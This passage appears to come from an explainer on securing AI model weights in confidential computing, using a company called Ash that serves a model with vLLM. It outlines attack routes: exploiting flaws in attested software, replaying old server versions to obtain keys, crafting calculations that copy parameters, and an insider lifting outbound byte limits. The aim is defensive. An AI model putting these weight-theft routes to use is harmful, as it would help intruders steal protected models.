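Ash can use attestation to check which software started, but not whether that software is safe. Suppose Ash approves a version of vLLM with a flaw that lets a caller run commands. The fingerprint matches, the broker releases the key, and the server decrypts the weights. An intruder who then exploits the flaw is inside the protected memory and can read everything the server can, even though the processor's encryption is working correctly.

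Flaws like this are common enough to plan for. Shi and colleagues counted 31 CVEs in vLLM and 18 in PyTorch, which has 2.4 million lines of code. Their attack with Alice and Bob relied on one of the vLLM flaws.

Ash also has to keep its list of approved fingerprints up to date. Every update to the model server produces a new fingerprint, which Ash must add before the new version can load the model. Ash must also remove the old fingerprint. Otherwise, someone who controls the host can start the old version, obtain the key and break in through a flaw that the update fixed.

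A smaller trusted program would leave fewer flaws to exploit. GIFT, for example, uses a small monitor to protect users' data and load the model's parameters into GPU memory. However, this monitor may not protect the weights, because its rules have to let the model combine parameters with a user's data to compute an answer. An intruder with his own account might be able to request calculations that copy parameters into his results. A monitor meant to protect weights would need stricter rules about which calculations the server may request.

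Ash can reduce the damage from a flawed server by combining protected memory with an outbound limit. The limit has to be outside the virtual machine, where an intruder in the model server can't change it. The host can't read the encrypted traffic, but it can count the bytes and stop a transfer that is far too large to be claim summaries. However, an intruder's accomplice at the hosting company can lift the limit.
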